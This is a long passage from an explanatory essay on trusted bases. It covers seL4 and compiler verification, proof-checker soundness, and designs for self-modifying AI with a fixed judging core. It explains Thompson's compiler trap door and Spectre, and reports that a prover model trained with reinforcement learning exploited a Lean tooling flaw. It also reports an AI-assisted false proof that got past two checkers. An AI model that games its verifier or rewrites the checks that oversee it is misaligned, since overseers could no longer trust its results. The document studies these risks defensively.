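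They started from an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what the kernel should do in response to each request. They proved that a more detailed specification, which also fixes the data structures and algorithms, does nothing that the abstract one forbids. They then proved the same relation between the C code and the detailed specification. Together, the two steps mean that everything the C code can do is something the abstract specification allows. A proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. (Proof assistants have small trusted kernels of their own.)

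If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and never gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever calls programs make to it. But the proof shows only that the code matches its specification, so a kernel that perfectly implements a bad specification would also pass.

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went on work specific to seL4 and the rest on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Before the proof of the C code was fully under way, student projects using the kernel and work on adapting it to another processor had exposed 16 defects in that code, and the proof exposed another 144.

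Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work. Adding one feature changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year because the feature affected many parts of the kernel.

Klein and colleagues said they had assumed that the compiler and linker translated the C code correctly, that the 600 lines of assembly language were correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code left the kernel in a proper initial state. They had also assumed that the kernel managed the processor's caches correctly and that the hardware behaved as they had modeled it.

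Later work took the compiler and linker off this list for some versions of the kernel. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein checked the compiled machine code rather than the compiler. They translated both the C code and the machine code into logic, using a detailed formal model of the Arm processor for the machine code. Automatic solvers then proved, function by function, that the two matched. A faulty compiler could no longer cause an unnoticed error in the functions they covered, but the guarantee now depended on the solvers and the processor model instead.

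Members of the seL4 team, including Klein, also strengthened the proof's guarantees. In 2011 they showed that the kernel enforces integrity, which means a program can't alter data unless its permissions allow it. In 2013 they showed that a suitably configured system also prevents information from leaking between programs, except through timing.

By 2025, proofs covered the C code for versions of seL4 on 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, x86 and RISC-V processors. The guarantee extended to the machine code only for RISC-V and 32-bit Arm, and the version that runs on several processor cores at once had no such proof. The proofs still assumed that the assembly language, start-up code, cache management and hardware worked correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory also have to be trusted, unless extra hardware confines them. The guarantees therefore differ between versions, and anyone who relies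 on seL4 has to check which ones apply to theirs.

### The compiler as an unexamined part

Anderson had warned that engineers who build a secure system must either certify that their compiler contains no trap doors or check its output independently. In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell explained how a trap door in a compiler could survive after someone recompiled the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in 1984 in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

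Thompson's attack takes three steps. The attacker first adds a rule to the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it inserts a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the source would notice this rule, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both rules into any compiler it compiles. Finally, the attacker compiles this version, installs it, and deletes both rules from the source.

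The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both rules. An administrator who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source has to use the installed one, which puts the rules back every time. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who rely on a compiler they can't trust, and he noted that someone could hide the same trick lower down, in the assembler or even the processor's microcode.

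David A. Wheeler gave the best-known reply in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). His test assumes that the suspect compiler A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles its source code S. The test also requires a second compiler T, preferably one with a different origin.

1. Use T to compile S. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile S. Call the result C.
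3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

B will usually look different from A, because T and A generate different machine code. But if A has not been tampered with, both are translations of S and should produce identical output from identical input, so C should equal A. If A contains Thompson's rules, it will differ from C unless T put the same rules into B.

T can be a slow compiler, and it can even contain trap doors, provided they don't affect this test. The test requires that compilers give the same output every time they run on the same input, and that the computer making the comparison isn't itself corrupt. A match then shows that A corresponds to S, but S may still contain a trap door that nobody has noticed.

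People who work on "bootstrappable builds" try to avoid starting from any large program that exists only as machine code. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced that they could build their collection of more than 22,000 packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. The program only turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. Its users write a slightly better assembler in hexadecimal, use it to build a better one, and continue through a simple C compiler to old and then modern versions of GCC, the standard free compiler.

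A patient person can check 357 bytes, or 714 hexadecimal digits, by hand. But the build still ran on an existing Linux kernel and a processor that nobody involved could inspect, and it used a ready-made interpreter of about 25 megabytes to run the build scripts. A corrupt kernel could in principle alter the 357 bytes as it loaded them.

The check on seL4's machine code uses the other option Anderson allowed, which is to examine the compiler's output. It would expose a secret password that any compiler had inserted into the functions it covers. However, the check takes a lot of work and protects only the program being checked.

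### Bugs in verified systems

Researchers have also looked for faults in software that came with a proof. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs whose meaning the language standard defines. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly.

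"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source code requires. An early version had translation errors in the front end, the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not yet cover. CompCert could also produce PowerPC instructions containing numbers too large for the space available. The formal model of the processor omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler would catch such numbers, which it did.

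CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time looking for wrong translations in the version under development in early 2011 and found none. No other compiler in the study did as well, and CompCert had none of the kinds of bug they had found in the optimising stages of all the others. Random tests can't show that no bugs remain, but the comparison with the other compilers is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

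In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several machines that have to coordinate, even when messages get lost or a machine crashes. All three systems came with proofs about how their machines coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested the systems and found 16 bugs.

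| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, disk or clients | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The tools that ran the verification | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Some of these were serious enough to crash a server or return wrong results to a client. One system lost its guarantee of consistency if the network delivered the same packet twice, because the proof assumed this wouldn't happen. In another case, the specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. A fault in the verification tools can be worse than either, since it may let an incorrect program pass verification.

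We can't infer from sixteen bugs in three research prototypes how common such faults are in general, but the bugs' locations are informative, because most lay where the verified part met something outside it. People who write such proofs must describe the outside world in a few assumptions, and they may know much less about disks and networks than about the algorithm they are verifying.

Spectre, an attack on processors that researchers disclosed in 2018, exploited a gap of this kind in the usual model of hardware. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. For example, a program may check that a position lies within a list before reading the item there. While the processor waits for the list's length to arrive from memory, it guesses that the check will succeed and reads the item. If an attacker has supplied a position far outside the list, the processor may read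 part of somebody's password.

The processor soon detects the error and discards the result. But if the program has already used the item to choose another memory location, the processor may have copied that location's contents into its cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker times reads from various locations. The fastest read shows which location is in the cache, and therefore what the item was.

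In the Spectre attack, every instruction gives the result that the processor's manual promises. The hardware was "working properly" in the Anderson panel's sense, and a proof about what each instruction computes remains valid. But such a proof usually leaves out how long instructions take. The seL4 developers had explicitly excluded timing from their theorem about information leaks, so Spectre doesn't refute the theorem, though someone who wanted secrecy had less of it than they might have thought.

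Since then, some of the researchers behind seL4 have worked on "time protection", in which the kernel divides the cache between programs and clears the processor's other temporary stores when it switches between them. The kernel can't do this completely unless the processor offers a way to clear every such store, so the guarantee would still depend on the manufacturer's promise that it does.

### What the comparison supports

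The record supports stopping at a trusted base, as long as people remember that anything in the base might be wrong. In the compiler tests and the study of distributed systems, researchers found bugs in the front ends, specifications, tools and connecting code, but none that contradicted a proof whose assumptions held. Someone looking for the next fault in such a system has far fewer places to look than in an ordinary one.

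Removing an item from the list of what must be trusted usually means adding another. The check on seL4's machine code replaces trust in a large compiler with trust in solvers and a model of the processor. Wheeler's test replaces the assumption that one compiler is honest with the assumption that two don't share a trap door. Both replacements are worthwhile because the new assumption is easier to check or less likely to be false.

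It also matters which assumption engineers work on. Suppose a guarantee rests on ten independent assumptions, nine of which are 99% likely to hold and one only 80%. The chance that all ten hold is 0.99^9 × 0.8, or about 73%. Proving one of the nine raises it to about 74%, while proving the doubtful one raises it to about 91%. A long proof about a part that was already reliable may therefore add very little.

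None of these systems evaluates its own replacement. To add a feature to seL4, people change the code, spend months repairing the proof and install the new version themselves. The kernel's task is also unusually easy to state, since it checks each request against permissions that someone else has set. A correct kernel will still let the wrong person read a file if those permissions allow it.

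## Proof checkers that check their own replacements

Some proof assistants can evaluate their own replacements, which seL4 can't do. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks the result. Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Checking a proof is tedious but simple, even though finding one can be extremely hard.

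### How a small kernel checks large proofs

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so different programs can do the two jobs. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) gives the example of a giant C program that runs on a cluster and searches for proofs by unverified methods. If it writes out each proof in full, a small checker can go through the steps and reject any invalid ones that a bug in the search program produces. Provers whose output a simple program can check satisfy the de Bruijn criterion.

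LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s, introduced a way to put the checker inside the prover. Its programming language has a data type for theorems, and only the operations that implement the logic's rules of inference can create a value of that type. Those operations form the kernel. The prover's other code can be arbitrarily complex, but it can't produce a theorem without calling the kernel. HOL Light, a later system with the same design, has a kernel of about 400 lines.

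This is the arrangement of proposer and judge from the delivery program, and it suits AI well. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* describes AI companies generating massive candidate proofs for unsolved problems in mathematics, which the proof assistant Lean then checks. A mathematician can rely on the result without reading the proof or understanding how the model found it, but still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the kernel can't detect that somebody has formalised the wrong problem.

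Davis and Myreen list three conditions for trusting a checker: its logic must be sound, its code must follow that logic, and the computer must run the code correctly. Logicians have studied the common logics for decades, and a checker with a few hundred lines of code is short enough to examine closely. The last condition is harder to meet. HOL Light's kernel runs on OCaml, and the source code for systems like OCaml takes up 15 to 50 megabytes.

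### How Milawa replaces its checker

Milawa is a proof assistant that Jared Davis built to verify and install better versions of its own checker. Its first checker, Level 1, accepts only the most primitive proof steps (Davis 2009, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*). Level 1 takes up the first 800 lines of a 1,700-line kernel, and Davis wrote it simply enough for people to verify by reading.

Level 1 proofs are very long. For example, suppose we have proved "A or B" and want "B or A". Level 1 has no rule for swapping the two halves, but it does have these:

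- For any A, conclude "not A, or A".
- From "A or B" and "not A, or C", conclude "B or C".

We apply the first rule to get "not A, or A", and then apply the second with A in place of C. The swap takes two extra steps each time. Regrouping "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)" takes eight. These steps add up, and a complete Level 1 proof that Milawa's most advanced features are sound would be far too large for Davis's computers to construct.

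Level 2 accepts regrouping and many other such shortcuts as single steps. Before the system can use it, someone has to prove what Davis calls its fidelity:

For every formula φ, if Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, then there is a proof of φ that Level 1 accepts.

The replacement then goes as follows.

1. A user defines Level 2 as a function in Milawa's logic, which is also a programming language.
2. The user gives the kernel a Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity.
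3. Level 1 checks the proof.
4. The user enters the command "switch", and the kernel uses Level 2 to check proofs from then on.
5. Level 2 checks a proof of Level 3's fidelity, and the process continues up to Level 11.

The system has eleven levels, so it replaces its checker ten times. Level 11 is a full theorem prover, and a single step can simplify a formula, split it into cases and apply earlier theorems.

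Every level's fidelity claim refers back to Level 1. Suppose Level 2 has accepted a proof that Level 3 is faithful. Since Level 2 is faithful, Level 1 also has a proof of that claim, and if Level 1 proves only truths, the claim is true. The same argument applies to each later level. Moore notes in *Milawa* that nobody has to generate the long Level 1 proofs, because Davis has proved that they exist.

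Faults therefore don't accumulate with each replacement, unlike in the earlier example of a firm that keeps installing new judges. If Level 1 and the machinery around it are correct, all ten replacements are too. But a single fault in either might let through a false fidelity claim, and the system could then install a checker that accepts anything.

Davis used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs, including the one about Level 11 itself, but he did not rely on it to check them. He translated its proof about each level into a form that the level below could check, so a mistake by Level 11 would have shown up as an invalid step. He thought that accepting a prover's result about itself without such a check would be like asking someone "Do you ever lie?"

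Milawa replaces its proof checker ten times, but a formula still counts as a theorem only if a Level 1 proof of it exists. The rest of the kernel also stays the same, including the code that carries out the "switch" command and the link between Milawa's logic and the programs the computer runs. That link matters because the fidelity proof is about a mathematical function, so it applies to the program the system runs only if the two match.

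### Faster judges but not stronger ones

Milawa can certify a new checker that accepts shorter proofs, but not one that proves more theorems, because the fidelity claim rules out any theorem that Level 1 couldn't prove.

The delivery firm could apply the same test to its own judge. A judge that tested new planners on twenty past days instead of a hundred, as the proposer once suggested, would fail, because a planner might save time on those twenty days and waste it on the other eighty. Suppose instead that the current planner needs 400 hours of driving for the hundred days. A new judge could reject a planner as soon as its running total reached 400, since testing more days can only add to the total. This judge would pass, because it would accept exactly the same planners as the current judge and often finish sooner.

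Suppose someone offers Milawa a checker with all of Level 1's rules and one new axiom, that Level 1 never proves a contradiction. Anyone who trusts Level 1 should accept this axiom. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the new checker would accept a statement that Level 1 can't prove. That makes the new checker's fidelity claim false. A sound checker can't accept a proof of a false claim, so Milawa has to reject the new checker even if the added axiom is true.

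This is less restrictive than it sounds. Level 11 makes it practical to prove many theorems whose Level 1 proofs would never fit in a computer's memory, and users of proof assistants rarely need axioms beyond those they start with. But the decision to adopt a stronger logic has to come from outside the system.

Fidelity doesn't prevent a user from installing a useless checker. A checker that rejects every proof satisfies the fidelity claim, since it never accepts anything that Level 1 couldn't prove. If a user installed it, the system would never prove another theorem or approve another replacement. Like the "fail-secure" servers of Lampson and his colleagues, Milawa guards against wrongly accepting something but relies on people to keep the system useful.

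The fidelity claim is also weaker than the claim that whatever the new checker accepts is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent checker can't in general prove the stronger claim about itself. Milawa's kernel requires only a proof of fidelity before it installs the new checker, and Davis's reasons for trusting Level 1 justify that step.

Davis and Myreen later checked those reasons in another proof assistant, HOL4, by proving that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's code follows it. They also wrote a small Lisp system called Jitawa to run the kernel, and verified its 8,200 lines of machine code. Together, these results show that Milawa on Jitawa never proves a false statement, however anyone uses "switch". The proof was possible in HOL4 because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. The guarantee depends on HOL4, a mathematical model of the processor and 200 lines of unverified C that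 set up the memory.

### What a checker needs to verify itself

Using HOL4, or a system like it, to verify itself raises a basic difficulty. As *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out, a bug in a prover might allow a false proof that the prover has no bugs. If prover A verifies prover B, we have to trust A, even when A and B are the same program. A successful self-verification is still some evidence of correctness, since most bugs would not allow such a false proof, and people who attempt self-verification often find bugs along the way.

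Gödel's theorem also limits self-verification. Proving that a checker accepts only truths also proves that it never accepts a contradiction, which a consistent checker can't prove in its own logic. Anyone who tries to make a checker verify itself must therefore either prove something weaker or assume something extra.

In 2006, John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to carry out two consistency proofs about its own logic. The usual way to show that a logic is consistent is to describe a collection of objects for which all its axioms are true. HOL Light's logic starts with an infinite set and builds larger sets from it. The description requires one set big enough to contain all of these, which HOL Light can't produce. Harrison therefore used ordinary HOL Light to prove the consistency of a version of its logic that lacks the axiom providing an infinite set. For the full logic, he added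 an axiom asserting that a sufficiently large set exists.

*Metamath Zero* (2019) counts Harrison's verification of HOL Light as the earliest known case of a theorem prover verifying its own implementation, though the verification was incomplete. Harrison worked from a translation of HOL Light's code into logic and didn't verify the translation. He also left OCaml out of the verification, and he noted that a user could make HOL Light unsound by altering strings, which OCaml allowed programs to modify.

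In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), Ramana Kumar and colleagues extended Harrison's work to cover the rules for introducing new definitions. Their soundness theorem has the form "if there is a set theory with an infinite set, then everything the kernel proves is true". The extra assumption is an explicit condition of the theorem rather than an axiom added to the system. Candle, a version of HOL Light that its developers verified down to machine code in 2022, depends on the same condition.

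Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, uses a logic in which proofs are programs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau and colleagues used Coq to verify a checker for most of this logic. They assumed that every well-formed program in the logic eventually finishes running. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, because running a proof of a contradiction would have to end in a proof in simplest form, and no contradiction has one. Proving the assumption in Coq would therefore also have proved Coq consistent.

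*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean that is itself written in Lean. It can check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official checker, which is written in C++. Carneiro has begun to prove that the program follows Lean's rules. That goal resembles fidelity in Milawa, and it doesn't require a proof that the rules are consistent. Proving consistency in Lean would require an assumption beyond Lean's own axioms, such as the existence of a larger set than those axioms provide.

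Most logicians believe all these assumptions. Proofs that rely on them do little to reassure somebody who doubts the logic itself, because they have at least as much reason to doubt the stronger assumption. The proofs are more useful against mistakes in the code, which are much more common than flaws in the logic.

### Where proof checkers have failed

Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs, which could let the system accept a false theorem. Sozeau and colleagues put the rate at about one a year. In a mailing-list discussion among Schmalz and other proof assistant users, one participant wrote that most, perhaps all, HOL systems had at some stage had trouble with tricky operations such as substituting one term for another. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, said in the same discussion that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had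 seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

Paulson's experience came from proofs written by people, who rarely stumble on a soundness bug without noticing that something is wrong. An AI system that produces proofs in bulk can run into such a bug far more often. If a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million, a mathematician who submits a hundred invalid attempts will almost certainly never see the fault, but a model that submits ten million will get about ten false theorems through.

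Training can make this worse. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) presents a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. The model's developers reported that some of its proofs had relied on a flaw in Lean's tooling. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so when the reward depends on the checker accepting a proof, a faulty proof that is accepted once makes similar proofs more likely, even if nobody intends this.

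Since then, people have used AI to look for such flaws directly. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, Lean's separate tool for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

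A more serious bug emerged within days. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it three days later. The kernel did not check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug could also get past comparator.

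Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after a soundness bug in its kernel was reported. According to their account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the proof was constructed to exploit both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

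This weakens the earlier argument for having two judges check the same change, which assumed that bad changes arise independently of the judges' faults. A proposer that searches for ways past both judges needs only one example that exploits both their faults, however rare such examples are. A second checker still helps, because the search has to find two bugs instead of one, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed in its current version by the time of the report.

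A second checker can repeat the original's mistakes if its author starts from the original code, even when a different person writes it in a different programming language. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the kernel's handling of these definitions.

Faults outside the kernel can be just as misleading. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying the blue checkmarks of a successful proof beside a few lines of nonsense. The security company found the flaw, which was in low-level code for handling text, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method. The company stressed that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel, but a user looking at the checkmarks could not have told the difference. The trusted base of a proof assistant therefore includes everything that conveys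 the kernel's result to the user.

Lean's developers have responded mainly by encouraging more checkers. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent kernels and note that disagreements between them expose bugs that none of them would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs these checkers on a collection of valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and finally by speed.

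Carneiro's project would try to prove the checker correct. The proof should get stuck wherever the checker is missing a check, while tests can expose the gap only if somebody thinks to write a proof that needs that check. Carneiro plans to use the work to justify future changes to Lean's kernel and its logic. People would still choose and install each change, but they would have a machine-checked reason to believe that the new kernel follows the rules.

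## Designs for AI with a core it cannot change

People decide when Milawa or Lean gets a new checker. Several designs for AI leave that decision to the system itself and rely on a fixed core to keep bad changes out.

### What the core has to contain

A fixed core needs five things to do its job:

1. the judge
2. the criterion
3. protected memory that holds them both
4. the only route by which changes reach the rest of the system
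5. a limit on the time and memory that each judgement may use

If designers leave any of these outside the core, the system can change it, and something else then has to judge that change.

Leaving the judge out of the core brings back the original problem, and leaving out the criterion is almost as bad. Suppose the delivery firm's judge is in the core but reads its criterion from an ordinary settings file. The proposer could change "less driving time" to "fewer deliveries", and the judge would correctly apply the new standard. The firm would then need a second judge for changes to the settings file. Without protected memory, any program on the machine could change the judge or the criterion, so each of those programs would need a judge too.

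The core also has to control every way of changing the planner, which is the reference monitor's second requirement applied to changes in code. Suppose the firm's backup program can restore an old planner without going through the judge. If a bad planner gets into the backups, the next person to restore them will install it.

The core has to set the judge's resource limit and decide what happens when time runs out. Suppose an ordinary scheduling program sets the judge's running time instead, and an update cuts it to one second, too short for any verdict. The installer will then accept every change if it treats a missing verdict as approval, or none if it treats one as refusal. Refusal is the safer default, though it blocks some good changes.

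These five things are still not the whole trusted base, which also includes the compiler and the hardware.

### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

The Gödel machine is the best-known design for a program that judges its own changes, and much less of it is fixed than the list above suggests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world, for example by assigning vans to routes. The other, the proof searcher, looks for worthwhile changes to any of the machine's software, including its own code.

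The machine's criterion is a utility function, usually the total reward it expects from now until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)].

The searcher starts with axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the environment, the rewards and u. It then works as follows.

1. It runs short programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording something the machine has just observed in its own memory. They therefore can't write an invalid line.
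2. One of these programs proposes a rewrite, which is itself a program that would change the machine's code.
3. An instruction called check() examines the last line of the proof. That line has to state that u(switch at t₁) > u(carry on at t₁), where t₁ is a time in the near future.
4. If it does, and t₁ has not already passed, check() hands control to the rewrite. The initial software contains no other way to do this.

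Schmidhuber's main theorem concerns the right-hand side of that inequality, the value of carrying on without the rewrite. A machine that carries on will keep searching and may find a better rewrite later, so this value already includes every rewrite it would find. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for any of them, and Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 days left and earns 100 a day. If it keeps searching, it will find a rewrite on day 10 that raises its earnings to 150 a day. The searcher now finds a rewrite that would earn 120 a day but delete the searcher.

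| Choice | First 10 days | Remaining 990 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 148,500 | 149,500 |
| Switch, and lose the searcher | 1,200 | 118,800 | 120,000 |
| Switch, and keep the searcher | 1,200 | 148,500 | 149,700 |

Although 120 is more than 100, the rewrite isn't better than carrying on, so the machine can't prove that it is. The machine could accept a version that kept the searcher, as long as it could prove that the search would still succeed on day 10. It doesn't have to calculate such totals exactly. Schmidhuber points out, for example, that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the change takes.

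"Globally optimal" compares a rewrite only with the alternatives the present searcher would find, so a far better rewrite may exist whose proof is too long for it. The theorem also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, and consistent axioms can be false. If one axiom is that a certain bridge is always open, the machine may prove that a planner is excellent even though it will strand half the vans when the bridge closes.

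Finding the first proof may also take far too long. Schmidhuber's proposed searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. If that program needs a million steps to write its proof, the search may need about 10²⁶ steps, or roughly three billion years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal up to a constant factor, which here is 10²⁰. The machine can improve its searcher later, but it has to use its current searcher to find the proof for that improvement. Schmidhuber suggests supplying useful theorems as extra axioms to help it start.

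### Whether the meta-levels collapse

People often ask Schmidhuber how the Gödel machine evaluates its own method of judging rewrites. He replies that all the meta-levels collapse into one. The software that the machine installs now will make further changes later, and these will affect the machine's total reward. A proof that the current rewrite is worthwhile must therefore take those later changes into account, so the machine doesn't need a separate judge for them.

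This is the second of the four answers to the regress, in which a procedure controls itself. Schmidhuber says that "there is no unmodifiable software at all". The rewrite can replace the searcher, the axioms, the utility function and check() itself. It cannot change only the hardware and a few parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, though the machine may build itself better hardware. At first, every change must therefore go through check(), but nothing requires this to remain true. If the machine replaces check(), the only protection against bad changes afterwards is the proof that justified the replacement.

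Perrier nevertheless lists the Gödel machine among systems in which something stays fixed, in this case the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial. Both descriptions are right, because the axioms and the utility function stay fixed while the machine proves that a change is worthwhile, but the change may then replace them.

After the collapse, the present judge has to evaluate the new judge by proving a theorem about it, which is hard. If the new software will also act on proofs, the machine generally has to show that whatever the new software proves is true, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

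A recent attempt to apply the design to language models has the same difficulties. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a self-improvement program for such models, matches its parts with those of the Gödel machine, and claims that the optimality guarantee carries over. Even if it does, the guarantee covers only changes that come with a certified proof. Axioms could describe a model's weights exactly, since they are just data, but it is harder to prove that one set of weights will earn more reward than another over a lifetime among real users.

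### A loop of evaluators or one fixed by fiat

Perrier's summary of *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, a 2012 chapter by Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, is that a real Gödel machine needs either a loop of evaluators or one evaluator fixed by fiat. In the chapter, "evaluator" probably means an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, rather than a judge. That is what the word means in the study of programming languages, and the chapter discusses "nested meta-circular evaluators". A meta-circular evaluator is an interpreter written in the language it runs.

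Interpreters also lead to a regress. To have full control over itself, a program may need to change the interpreter that runs it. But that interpreter is a program too, and something has to run it. In the 1980s, programmers pictured the result as a "reflective tower", in which each interpreter runs on the one above it and every program can change the interpreter directly above it.

Steunebrink explained the problem in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). Any real tower of interpreters must have a top level, an interpreter whose internal state the programs below can't inspect. In an endless tower, the meaning of the machine's instructions would be unfounded or circular, because each level gets its meaning from the next.

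Steunebrink's own system, Sleight, has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To go up a floor, a program takes a state off the stack, and the same interpreter continues from there. To go down, it puts the current state on the stack. Steunebrink called this a "reflective bungalow". On an ordinary desktop computer, a program can inspect itself about 50 million times a second and change what it finds. It can easily cripple itself this way, but Steunebrink said it can't crash the virtual machine underneath.

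Sleight therefore takes the second option and fixes the virtual machine by fiat. The remark shows that the interpreter belongs in the trusted base along with the compiler, since a system that can change what the interpreter does with the instruction "reject" can bypass even a flawless judge. It doesn't show that a self-modifying reasoner needs a permanent judge, because the virtual machine judges nothing.

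### Suggester and verifier

The Gödel machine searches for its proofs in a fixed order because its designer wanted a theorem about the search. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a looser design. A suggester proposes an action, which may be a rewrite of the agent, together with a proof that the action is acceptable. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it takes a safe default action.

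The suggester can use any method and can change any number of times. If designers make the verifier the fixed core, they can guarantee that every action the agent takes, apart from the default, comes with a valid proof that it meets the criterion. But the suggester may never find such a proof.

Suppose the delivery firm builds its program this way. The law limits drivers to nine hours a day on the road, so the verifier accepts a new planner only with a proof that it never assigns a longer route. The new planner must also run faster than the current one on the hundred test days and deliver at least as many parcels.

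The current planner lists a large number of possible routes and throws out those that take more than nine hours. It needs a minute to plan a day. The suggester proposes one that builds each route a stop at a time, adding a stop only if the whole round trip, with that stop included, still takes nine hours or less. It comes with this proof:

1. A route with no stops takes zero hours, which is within the limit.
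2. If a route is within the limit, it is still within the limit after the planner adds a stop, because the planner checks this first.
3. By induction, every route the planner produces is within the limit.

The verifier confirms that each line follows and that the second line correctly describes the planner's code. It then runs the tests. The new planner takes six seconds a day and delivers just as many parcels, so the core installs it.

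Next, the suggester finds an even faster planner, but its only proof that this planner keeps to the nine-hour limit uses an axiom that the verifier doesn't accept. The suggester therefore proposes a new verifier with the same rules plus that axiom. The core rejects the proposal, however strong the case for the axiom, because it can install only a new planner or a new suggester.

Even a core that considered requests to change its logic would usually have to reject them, because it generally can't prove in the old logic that a stronger one is sound. Milawa has the same limitation when it is given a proof checker with an extra axiom.

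The refusal deprives the firm of a faster planner that may be safe. The suggester can look for a proof in the old logic, or engineers can examine the axiom and install the new verifier themselves. Fallenstein and Soares consider a harder case, in which a Gödel machine tries to replace itself with one whose proof searcher is only slightly different. They find that even this small change runs into the Löbian obstacle.

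### Cores that work without proofs about each change

Most changes to an AI system don't come with proofs, and two other designs try to do without them. In *GOLEM* (2014), Ben Goertzel proposes a fixed core that relies on predictions. The system keeps a record of its past. One fixed component tests candidate prediction programs by checking how well each would have forecast later entries in that record from earlier ones. The best predictor then estimates what would happen if each candidate control program ran the system. A second fixed component scores those outcomes against the goal, and a third installs the control program with the highest expected score.

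The program in charge, the predictor and the method of searching for candidates can all change completely, but the goal, the test for predictors and the rule for choosing stay the same. Goertzel argues informally, without a theorem, that such a system would probably keep its initial goal while becoming much more intelligent.

The argument depends heavily on the predictor. Three years of delivery records may show which program best forecasts an ordinary day, but they are much weaker evidence of what will happen under a planner that negotiates with customers or buys its own vans, because they contain nothing like it. The larger the proposed improvement, the less the fixed test can show about whether the predictor is right.

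Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, divides the system differently. Her design has a "core", a small learning agent that never changes, and an "envelope", a computer on which the core can run programs. The core treats the envelope as part of its environment, but knows more about it than about the rest. It learns from experience which programs are worth running and how much computing time to give them, so the programs can become far more sophisticated than the core.

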